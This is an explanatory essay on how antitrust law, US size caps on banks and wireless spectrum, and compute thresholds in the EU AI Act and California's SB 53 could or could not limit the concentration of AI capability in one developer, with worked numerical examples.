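# Antitrust tools as limits on the concentration of AI capability

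## What antitrust law limits, and what a limit on AI capability would be

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside North America, governs how firms may compete, combine and grow. In the United States it dates from 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act against the industrial trusts, which put nominally rival companies under common control. Courts and enforcement agencies have since used that act and later statutes to jail price-fixers, block mergers, split up companies and make dominant firms deal with rivals on set terms. Could any of these powers also limit how much one AI developer, or one AI system, can do?

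Antitrust lawyers measure market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. They usually infer it from the firm's share of sales. They do not measure capability, which is what a system or a developer can do. A developer can have most of the customers with a mediocre model, or have the best model and no customers for it. Whether a limit on market power would also limit capability depends on what exactly the law forbids.

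### The statutes and their tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", which read literally would cover two people forming a partnership. The Supreme Court long ago confined it to unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its overview of the statutes. Judges decide most cases under this "rule of reason" by weighing the agreement's effect on competition. They accept no justification when rivals fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, which are known as per se offences. The penalties run to $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual. Because section 1 requires an agreement between separate parties, it does not apply to a developer that grows on its own, but it can apply to several developers who agree to hold back.

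Section 2 applies to single firms and prohibits monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by exclusionary conduct. According to the FTC's guidance, courts first ask whether the firm has monopoly power in some market, meaning a lasting ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. They rarely find it when the firm has less than 50 percent of sales, and some courts have required much more. Even a high share is not enough if new entrants could soon reduce it. Courts then look at how the firm gained or kept its position. Exclusive supply contracts and tying one product to another may count against the firm, which may respond with a business justification. Microsoft violated section 2 by putting its own browser into every copy of Windows and making rival browsers technically awkward to use.

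Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 governs mergers and prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC, which share enforcement, need not wait for a monopoly to form. The Department treats section 7 as a way to stop anticompetitive tendencies when they first appear. The section also applies to partial acquisitions, since the statutory text in Justia's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024) covers "the whole or any part" of another firm's stock. Since 1976 companies have had to notify the government of large deals in advance, and the agencies typically see 35 to 50 a week, according to *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to FTC staff by the agency's chairman, Ferguson (2025).

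The European Union has a counterpart to each provision. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve production or technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and real competition remains. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A firm is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers, and EU courts presume dominance from a market share of 50 percent. Holding a dominant position is lawful, as holding a monopoly can be in the US, but charging unfairly high prices can be an abuse, whereas US law lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes.

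Under the EU Merger Regulation, the European Commission blocks mergers that would significantly impede effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines for applying that test. They cover deals notified from 1 January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) reports. The guidelines include the Commission's first guidance on purchases meant to shut down a rival's developing product, and they explain when a merger that makes a firm bigger may help competition. The Commission has approved over 99 percent of past mergers.

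### Why being the best is lawful

The rule that governs US monopoly cases comes from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.*, a 1966 Supreme Court decision in a dispute over burglar alarms. Grinnell made plumbing supplies and fire sprinklers, and controlled three companies whose central stations received alarm signals from customers' premises and alerted the police or fire department. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the three companies had over 87 percent of the national business in insurer-accredited stations, and the largest, ADT, had 73 percent. The companies had divided territories and services among themselves since 1906 and had bought some 30 competitors. ADT cut its rates where it had competitors, raised them in cities where it had none, and threatened to retaliate against firms that considered entering the market.

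In Grinnell, the Court held that monopolisation requires both monopoly power in the relevant market and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power, as distinct from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The company lost easily on both elements. But under this test, a firm may lawfully become a monopolist by making a better product, or even by luck.

Later authorities have confirmed this protection. In the telephone case *Verizon v. Trinko*, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* accepted that section 2 "does not prohibit monopoly status in and of itself". The Supreme Court's 2004 decision went further and called the lawful use of monopoly power "an important element of the free-market system", a passage highlighted in vLex's *Supreme Court Hangs Up On A Call To Use Antitrust Law*. The Court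 reasoned that the hope of monopoly profits draws firms into risky investment. The law also does not require any set number of competitors, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* (2006) points out.

Suppose one developer trains a model far better than anyone else's, using its own research and chips bought on the open market, and takes 90 percent of sales. It has monopoly power but has committed no offence. If it had also signed exclusive contracts for the chip supply that left rivals unable to train models at all, the government might have a case based on those contracts.

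A court that finds a violation can order two kinds of remedy, and *Grinnell* had both. A structural remedy changes what a firm owns, and a behavioural remedy changes what it does. The trial judge ordered the first kind when he told Grinnell to give up its stakes in the three alarm companies, a forced sale or spin-off that lawyers call divestiture. He ordered the second when he made the alarm companies file their price lists with the Department of Justice. The Supreme Court upheld the divestiture but thought it did not go far enough, because ADT alone would still have been the only accredited provider in 92 of its 115 cities. It sent the case back for some divestiture within ADT and for relief against the five-year contracts that kept customers from leaving. The Court's aim was to "break up or render impotent the monopoly power", and nobody proposed limiting how well the alarms worked.

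### Measuring concentration

For mergers, where the law looks ahead, the agencies use a number. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. It approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024). For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

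A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that much. If the two smallest firms here merge, with shares of 20 and 10 percent, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. Under the merger guidelines they issued in 2023, the two US agencies presume a merger unlawful if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, or gives the merged firm over 30 percent of the market. The companies may rebut the presumption, but under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* they need stronger evidence the further the deal exceeds the thresholds. The guidelines do not bind courts, though judges have often cited them.

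Suppose instead that nobody merges and the leader wins customers, so that the shares become 60, 20, 15 and 5. The HHI rises to 4,250. That increase of 1,250 points is three times what the merger would have caused. Section 7 does not apply, because nobody acquired anything, and the agencies' numerical test for acquisitions has no equivalent for growth from winning customers. Section 2 applies only if the leader did something exclusionary.

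The index also depends on what counts as the market. Grinnell's companies argued that burglar alarms and fire alarms were separate businesses, and that they faced competition from night watchmen and bells on the wall. The Court grouped the alarm services together and excluded the watchmen and bells, which produced the 87 percent figure. AI developers could similarly dispute whether coding assistants, chatbots and paid access to a model for other companies' software form one market or several. If a court defined a market with five developers or fewer, the HHI could not fall below 2,000 however they split the sales, and a merger between any two of substantial size would trigger the presumption.

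### Prices or power

The Biden administration issued the 2023 guidelines, and many people expected the next administration to scrap them. In February 2025, the FTC announced that Ferguson, President Trump's pick for chairman, was keeping them on the ground that "stability is good for the enforcement agencies". Reason's *Meet the New FTC* objected to the decision, arguing that the guidelines replaced the consumer welfare standard with an outdated reliance on market shares.

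Under the consumer welfare standard, enforcers judge a merger or a practice by its effects on buyers, chiefly through price, output and quality. Robert Bork and other Chicago school scholars persuaded courts to adopt it, starting in the 1970s. They were reacting against decisions like *Brown Shoe* (1962), in which the Supreme Court stopped a merger that would have given the combined firm about 5 percent of a market. They argued that size often comes from efficiency and that punishing it makes customers pay more. They also valued a test that economists could apply with evidence, since a judge asked to weigh "power" might follow his own politics.

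The rival tradition is named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, who thought concentrated private power endangered self-government whatever its effect on prices. His modern followers want enforcers to protect workers, small suppliers and the political system as well as consumers. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) describes one version of the argument, that large firms and their rich owners are politically dangerous because they can influence government.

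Reason's complaint about market shares is weaker than it looks, because the 1,800 and 100 thresholds first appeared in the 1982 guidelines, under President Reagan and at the height of the Chicago school's influence. The agencies loosened them in 2010 and restored them in 2023. The deeper disagreement is over whether power is a harm when prices are low, and it matters a lot for AI. If a developer far ahead of everyone sells excellent service cheaply, an enforcer who looks only at consumer welfare has no grounds to object. A follower of Brandeis does, but would still face *Grinnell* as an obstacle in court and would probably need a new statute.

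### Three things a limit could bind

"Limiting AI capability" could mean limiting what one system can do. It could also mean limiting what one developer can do with all its systems, computing power and staff, or limiting that developer's share of what the whole industry can do. Even in a small invented example, a developer can meet one of these limits while exceeding another.

In a simple hypothetical case, three developers each run copies of a single model. One measure of a model's capability is the longest task it can reliably finish, in hours of skilled human work. A very crude measure of a developer's capability is that figure multiplied by the number of copies the developer can run at once.

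| Developer | Longest task (hours) | Copies | Total capability | Share of industry capability | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 10% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 50% | 10% |
| C | 20 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 40% | 30% |

A ceiling of 30 hours on any one system would stop only A, the smallest developer by total capability. A ceiling of 180,000 on a developer's total would stop only B, and so would a rule that no developer may hold more than 45 percent of the industry's capability. Those two rules agree only because of the numbers in this example. If all three developers doubled their copies, C would also exceed the ceiling on totals, but no one's share would change. If C went bankrupt, B's share would rise to 83 percent, although B could do nothing new. An antitrust enforcer would look at the last column and investigate A rather than B, because B uses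 most of its copies for its own research, which brings in no sales.

Antitrust remedies also work differently on AI capability. When a court splits up an alarm company, each successor gets some of the stations, but if it splits B in two, each half can keep a complete copy of the model. The halves divide the chips and staff, so each has a quarter of the industry's capability, but both now own the 20-hour system, which is as capable as before. A merger can raise total capability above the sum of the two firms'. If B buys A and runs A's better model on all the chips, the combined total is 11,000 × 40 = 440,000, compared with 240,000 for the two firms apart.

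All of this assumes a unit of capability, but no agreed unit exists. Two copies of a model that can finish 20-hour tasks cannot necessarily finish a 40-hour task, so even the multiplication in the table is doubtful. Lawmakers who wanted a number have mostly used the computing power used to train a model as a proxy.

### Why anyone wants a limit

As of late 2026, three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. People worry about this concentration for several reasons, which do not all call for the same limit.

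The most conventional worry is about prices and innovation. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that large incumbents tend to improve their existing products and may withhold inventions that threaten them. AT&T invented the answering machine while it was the US telephone monopoly and kept it off the market. Corrigan also fears a "digital monoculture" in which a few firms build nearly identical systems with the same weak points. He concedes that some competition raises innovation but too much can leave firms without the profits to pay for research. This worry is about markets, and the existing statutes suit it fairly well.

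Dependence on a provider is a separate concern. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a kind of private governance, in which a provider's contract terms and technical choices work like public rules for customers who cannot negotiate or leave. Several competing models may run on one company's cloud, so a market can look varied and still depend on a single supplier. Marciniak sees the greatest risk where an important service is hard to replace, its provider's decisions are opaque and no effective review exists; he does not treat size as a wrong in itself. Rights to switch provider or appeal a decision would do more to address these problems than a ceiling on capability, which would do little.

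Brandeis's political worry was about the influence that large firms gain from their money. An AI developer could also gain influence from its systems. If they were far more capable than the government's, the firm could out-argue, out-research or out-plan the officials who are supposed to supervise it. This risk depends on the developer's total capability, including whatever it keeps for internal use, which sales figures don't measure.

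The last concern is that a single actor could get far ahead of the rest. If one developer's systems greatly outclass all others, no one else has systems of similar strength to counter a serious mistake in training them or a decision by a few people to misuse them. This danger depends on the gap between first and second place, which a cap on shares addresses more directly than a cap on any one system. But the remedy has a drawback that ordinary antitrust measures, such as splitting up a phone company, seldom have. Spreading a dangerous capability among more developers makes each of them less dominant but puts the capability in more hands, so someone who mainly fears misuse may prefer one closely watched leader to five equals.

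## Ceilings on size in banking and wireless spectrum

For banks and mobile phone carriers, the US has gone further than the rebuttable HHI thresholds and set size limits that a firm may not exceed, even if it has done nothing wrong. Congress set a limit for banks in 1994 and another in 2010. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, had one for carriers until 2003.

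### The two limits on banks

Before 1994, federal law mostly kept banks from buying banks in other states. The Riegle-Neal Act removed that barrier in 1994, and Congress added a ceiling to calm fears that a few large banks would buy up the rest. Under section 1842(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve may not approve the purchase of an out-of-state bank if the buyer would then control more than 10 percent of all deposits at insured institutions in the country. That total includes the part of a large account that deposit insurance doesn't cover. A separate limit of 30 percent applies within a single state, though states can alter it.

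In 1994, no bank was close to the ceiling of 10 percent of US deposits. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US financial regulators, reports in its *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) that acquisitions later brought three banks up to the ceiling, and that Bank of America exceeded it by buying institutions the rule did not cover. At the time, the rule exempted savings institutions, and it still exempts purchases in the buyer's home state. It also counts only deposits, so a bank at the ceiling could give up some deposits, borrow the same amount elsewhere and then make an acquisition, ending up no smaller and with less stable funding.

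Congress addressed that last problem after the financial crisis, in section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The provision, now section 1852 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, bars a financial company from buying or merging with another company if its liabilities would then exceed 10 percent of the liabilities of all financial companies. For most US firms, the statute has its own definition:

liabilities = risk-weighted assets − regulatory capital

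Risk-weighting means multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk. A bank with $1,000 billion of assets at an average weight of 60 percent has $600 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has $80 billion of capital, its liabilities for this purpose are 600 − 80 = $520 billion. The calculation includes commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet.

The Federal Reserve adds up the figures that financial companies report and averages the totals for the last two year-ends. In its notice for 2023, it averaged $23.47 trillion and $23.92 trillion to get $23.69 trillion (Federal Reserve, 2023). The total in force until June 2027 is about $23.8 trillion, which makes the ceiling $2.38 trillion, according to PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026).

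The size measure was awkward to set up even in banking, where companies report their accounts to regulators. Some companies that owned a bank, such as retailers, had never calculated risk-weighted assets. The Financial Stability Oversight Council recommended using their ordinary accounts instead, although for bank holding companies the statutory method gives a total 37 percent lower than ordinary accounting does. Foreign firms count only their US operations, so a large foreign bank with a small US business could buy a very large US firm even though that firm would not be allowed to buy the foreign bank.

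Neither limit restricts internal growth, so a bank that wins deposits by opening branches or paying higher interest can reach 15 or 20 percent without breaking either rule. Both statutes exempt the purchase of a failing bank, and section 622 also exempts deals that add only a trivial amount.

### JPMorgan passes 10 percent

By 2014, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo each held more than 10 percent of US deposits (Tully, 2023, *JPMorgan clears the First Republic wreckage*), partly because they had rescued troubled firms during the 2008 crisis. As Congress intended, the ceiling then kept all three from buying rival banks for about a decade.

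JPMorgan kept growing anyway. Its deposits rose by 7.9 percent in the year to June 2017, according to Gull, a writer at S&P Global Market Intelligence. It has opened over 1,000 branches since 2018, many of them in places where it had few customers, according to JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Annual Report*. *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*, a Risk.net analysis of Federal Reserve data, reports that the bank's US offices held $1.95 trillion in deposits in early 2023, or 11.2 percent of the country's $17.45 trillion. Tully gives a higher share, 16.1 percent, but the Risk.net figure is closer to what the statute counts.

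Then First Republic failed after months of withdrawals. Its deposits fell from $176.4 billion at the end of 2022 to $104.5 billion at the end of March 2023, according to S&P Global. On 1 May 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells off failed banks, sold nearly all of First Republic to JPMorgan. The sale included $92 billion of deposits, which raised JPMorgan's share by about half a percentage point, to roughly 11.7 percent. The ceiling would have blocked the purchase if First Republic had been healthy.

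The exemption helps the FDIC, which must find a buyer quickly and at the lowest cost to its insurance fund. JPMorgan Chase (2023) stressed that it had won a competitive auction that kept that cost down. But the largest banks are often best able to bid in a crisis, so the ceiling stops applying to them just when they have the most to buy. Better Markets (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that First Republic's trouble had been visible for months and that regulators should have found a way to close it without turning to a megabank.

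In 2011, the Financial Stability Oversight Council observed that large banks had rarely raised their share much except by buying other banks. It expected the two limits to keep them from going far above 10 percent. That forecast has held up fairly well for JPMorgan, which gained only about a percentage point in the nine years before it bought First Republic. People seldom change banks, so blocking acquisitions slows a bank's growth a lot. An AI developer can grow much faster without acquisitions, by ordering more chips and training a better model, so a rule limited to acquisitions would slow it much less.

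### The Brown-Kaufman amendment

In April 2010, Senators Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware proposed to limit the size of banks regardless of how they had grown. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Safe, Accountable, Fair, and Efficient Banking Act of 2010* (2010), came to a vote as an amendment to what became Dodd-Frank. It would have turned the 10 percent deposit limit into a strict cap. According to Americans for Financial Reform (2010), a coalition that supported the bill, it would also have limited a bank holding company's other liabilities to 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). GDP was then near $15 trillion, so the limit was about $300 billion. The six largest banks would have had to shrink, according to HuffPost (2010).

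Brown argued that banks too big to fail had an unfair advantage over smaller ones and put everyone else at risk. He pointed out that the assets of the six largest banks had grown from 17 percent of GDP to 63 percent in the fifteen years to 2010. His supporters outside the left included Richard Fisher, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, and the conservative commentator Arnold Kling.

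Senator Mark Warner of Virginia replied that the cap was arbitrary and that regulators should look at how much risk a bank took and how closely it was tied to others. According to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*, he added that only four of the world's 50 largest banks were American and that the main bill already had a 10 percent limit on liabilities. The last point was weak because that limit applied to acquisitions and would not shrink any existing bank. His point about risk was stronger, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council later accepted that a firm well below 10 percent could still endanger the system if it failed.

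Another objection to size caps is that big banks are cheaper to run. The Council reviewed the research and found little support for this at the sizes in question. Most studies of data from before 2000 found that the savings ran out between $100 million and $25 billion of assets, far below any bank near the ceiling. Some newer studies found savings even for the largest banks, though often modest ones, but no study had data on sizes that banks had not yet reached.

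The Senate rejected the amendment by 33 votes to 61 on 6 May 2010 (Calhoun 2010, *Wall Street Reform*). Three Republicans voted for it, while Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who had written the main bill, voted against. Kaufman thought the main bill did too little about the largest banks but voted for it two weeks later (University of Delaware Library, *Dodd-Frank*). Congress has therefore limited acquisitions by large banks but declined to cap their overall size.

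### The spectrum cap

The FCC's ceiling applied to an input, the radio spectrum that mobile carriers need a licence to use. A carrier with more megahertz (MHz) can handle more calls and data from each tower. In the early 1990s, most American cities had two mobile carriers with 25 MHz each. The FCC was about to auction another 120 MHz and worried that the existing carriers would buy it to keep new ones out. In 1994, it ruled that no carrier could hold more than 45 MHz in any area. The cap covered about 180 MHz in total, so each area had room for at least four carriers.

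Because carriers can get spectrum only through licences, this ceiling covered every way to get more, including winning an auction. It did not limit how much a carrier did with its share, so a carrier at 45 MHz could still double its customers by building more towers or using better equipment.

The FCC also counted part-ownership of another carrier towards the cap, with some exceptions. When it reviewed the rule in 1999, it kept the 45 MHz limit but relaxed it for rural areas and let passive institutional investors hold larger stakes without those stakes counting towards the cap, according to the FCC's *Common carrier services*. The carriers complained that they needed more spectrum for the coming third generation of mobile service. The FCC promised to look for some, but Tom Wheeler, who then ran their trade association, told RCR Wireless in *FCC Keeps Spectrum Cap for Urban Markets* that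 this would take too long.

In November 2001, the FCC gave the carriers most of what they wanted, voting 3–1 to raise the spectrum cap to 55 MHz at once and abolish it on 1 January 2003. *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that three large carriers, including Verizon Wireless, were already at the 45 MHz limit in several markets. The FCC reasoned that several carriers now competed in most places and that it could judge each deal better on its own facts than with a single national limit. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* replaced the cap with case-by-case review of transactions and left open the option of developing guidelines with the Department of Justice.

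The FCC soon adopted a numerical threshold for those reviews, known as a screen. In 2004, when Cingular bought AT&T Wireless, the FCC looked closely at markets where the merged carrier would hold 70 MHz or more, about a third of the spectrum then suitable for mobile phones. If a deal reaches the screen in a market, the FCC investigates that market more closely and may then approve the deal, refuse it or require the carrier to sell some spectrum. The FCC approved Cingular's purchase on condition that it sell assets in some markets. It has since raised the screen as more spectrum has come into use, keeping it at about a third of the total.

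Gregson reported in *FCC to dissolve spectrum cap by January 2003* that analysts expected mergers once the cap was gone, and they were right. The US had six national carriers in 2003 and three by 2020. The end of the cap did not cause all of this, since regulators still had to approve each merger and could have refused. But a screen leaves the decision to officials, who can be persuaded. The old 45 MHz cap would not have lasted in any case, because total spectrum has grown so much that each of the three carriers now holds several times that amount. A ceiling set in megahertz, or in chips, soon becomes too low in an industry that keeps adding capacity, while one set as a share of the total rises with it.

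### A 10 percent ceiling on AI compute

Compute is the obvious thing to count for AI because, like spectrum, it is a scarce physical input. A ceiling on a developer's share of compute would cover all the compute it holds, while the thresholds in existing AI laws are based on the compute used to train a single model.

Suppose the world has 20 million identical AI chips. Developer D owns 1.5 million of them, or 7.5 percent, and cloud provider P owns 5 million, which it rents out. The numbers are invented. The table compares a bank-style ceiling, which covers only acquisitions and exempts failing firms, with a stricter ceiling in the style of Brown and Kaufman that covers all growth.

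| What D does | D's share afterwards | Ceiling on acquisitions | Ceiling on all growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a healthy rival with 0.7 million chips | 11.0% | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Buys the same rival as it fails | 11.0% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Buys 0.7 million new chips | 10.6% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Rents 0.7 million chips from P | Owns 7.5%, uses 11.0% | Allowed | Depends on who counts as the holder |

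The ceiling on acquisitions would stop only the first of these moves, and it would barely slow developers' growth, since they mostly expand by buying or renting chips. It might still be worth having because it would stop a leader from absorbing its rivals. Lawmakers would have less reason to exempt acquisitions of failing firms than they had with banks. The FDIC must protect depositors within days, whereas a bankrupt developer could sell its chips to several buyers over a few months. Customers who relied on its models might need help sooner, though.

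The stricter ceiling would let D buy about 556,000 new chips before it reached 10 percent, if nobody else bought any. D could buy more if the rest of the industry expanded too. Once the total reached 40 million chips, D could own 4 million, over twice what it has now, and could train a much more capable model. A ceiling on shares therefore limits how far one developer can pull ahead in compute, but not how capable its systems become. It only partly limits a developer's lead in capability, because a developer with better training methods gets more out of each chip, much as a carrier with better equipment got more out of each megahertz.

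A strict ceiling also sets a minimum number of firms. If nobody may hold more than 10 percent, at least ten firms must share the total. This hardly matters in banking, where there are thousands of firms. A 10 percent ceiling on chips would not necessarily require ten leading AI developers, because cloud providers and ordinary businesses also own many chips. But if the law counted only developers' chips, and there were five developers, they could all comply only by leaving half the chips idle or selling them to someone else.

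Such a ceiling would probably sacrifice more of the benefits of size than the ceiling on banks did. The research on banks found few savings from great size, but developers buy more compute because larger training runs have kept producing better models. Warner's point about foreign banks would come up again, because a US ceiling would not bind developers in China.

To enforce a ceiling on compute, someone would have to count it. The Federal Reserve can measure the size of banks because they must file regular accounts. Congress would have to create a similar reporting duty for compute, perhaps with the Commerce Department in charge. Sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips would be a good start. The agency would also need a formula to put different kinds of chips on a common scale, as risk weights do for loans and bonds. It would have to estimate the chips in countries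 that do not report.

A ceiling on AI chips could not simply copy the Federal Reserve's two-year average. The financial sector's total rose by only about 2 percent between the year-ends in the 2023 notice, so averaging them made little difference. If the number of AI chips had doubled in a year, from 10 million to 20 million, the average would be 15 million and the ceiling 1.5 million. D would then reach the limit with 7.5 percent of the existing chips.

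Leasing is the hardest problem. If the law counts chips by owner, D can rent as many as it likes from P and stay at 7.5 percent. A bank at the deposit ceiling could similarly borrow elsewhere and stay just as large. P would be at 25 percent and would have to sell chips, even if it had never trained a model. If P also owned part of D, the agency would need something like the FCC's rules on part-ownership to decide whether to count their chips together.

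Counting chips by user is closer to what matters, but the result then depends on the period measured. D could rent 4.8 million chips from P for one month to train a model. Averaged over a year, that adds only 0.4 million chips and puts D at 9.5 percent of the world's total, within the limit. During that month, though, D would be using 6.3 million chips, or 31.5 percent. A count on 31 December would miss a rental that ended in November. The agency could instead judge each developer by its busiest month, but cloud providers would then have to report each customer's chip use every month.

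## Compute thresholds in AI law and the problem of measuring capability

The EU and California place duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of operations, but neither the US nor the EU caps the compute that an AI developer may hold. Anyone drafting a ceiling on capability would probably start from those thresholds, so it matters how well they track what a model can do.

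### The two numbers in force

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", chiefly those with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (simple arithmetic steps such as multiplications), according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

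The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the training data. The criteria also include the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

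The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold on its own but has not yet done so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their own firms. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Parliament and Council amended the act that July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

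California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its compute threshold is ten times higher. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer, and counts as a large one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

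Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as further rules for the same developers.

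None of these duties limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Under the EU act, the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer that does all this may train its next model with 10²⁷ operations, or 10²⁸. Passing 10²⁶ operations only adds paperwork, whereas US regulators refuse a bank acquisition that would take the buyer past 10 percent of the country's deposits.

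### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators chose compute because more of it reliably produces better models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. C is the training compute, used in the most efficient way. C₀ is a constant that depends on the training method and the data, and α is the exponent, estimated at about 0.05. Later researchers added a constant for the part of text that no model could predict.

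With α at 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A model that always gives the right word a one in 8 chance has a loss of 2.08. Cutting that loss by 11 percent raises the chance to about one in 6.4 for every word, an increase of about 25 percent.

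There are practical reasons too. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to favour ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first criterion well, because a developer knows its compute budget in advance but cannot know how capable the model will be. It is harder for outsiders to verify. Developers rarely publish the figure, and outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30, according to Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. If the estimate for a model is 2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, a range that includes both legal thresholds. For most leading models of the past year, no estimate exists. Regulators can require developers to report the figure, so this is mainly a problem for other outsiders.

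Fixed thresholds also go out of date quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If OpenAI could use all of this capacity for one training run at 30 percent of peak speed, it would pass the EU's threshold in under three hours and California's in a little over a day.

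### Where the count goes wrong

More efficient training methods are the most obvious problem. In the scaling formula, a better method lowers C₀. If C₀ falls to a third of its value, a developer gets the same loss from a third of the compute, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is as good as one that used to take 3 × 10²⁵. Training compute is usually approximated as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters used at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was about as good as OpenAI's leading general model on many standard tests, with about a third of the compute needed to trigger the EU's presumption.

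Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, can add a lot of capability for little compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into a reasoning model called R1, with about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's training had taken. V3 had scored 39 percent on a hard American school mathematics competition, and R1 scored 80 percent. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but adding 5 percent to the total would rarely push a model over the threshold. Kaplan's formula doesn't predict this gain either, because it estimates how well a model guesses text rather than how well it solves problems.

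Distillation goes further by training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned a much smaller open model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and that model scored 73 percent in the same competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the small model, it scored 47 percent. The AI Act's recital on compute, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, counts the generation of synthetic data, but this adds almost nothing to the total. If each example had 5,000 tokens, generating them all took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned in February 2025 that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermined the threshold.

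These three problems make the threshold too high for some models, while France and Germany complained that it is too low for others. Both can be true, because as compute gets cheaper, many ordinary models pass 10²⁵ and a few very capable ones stay under it.

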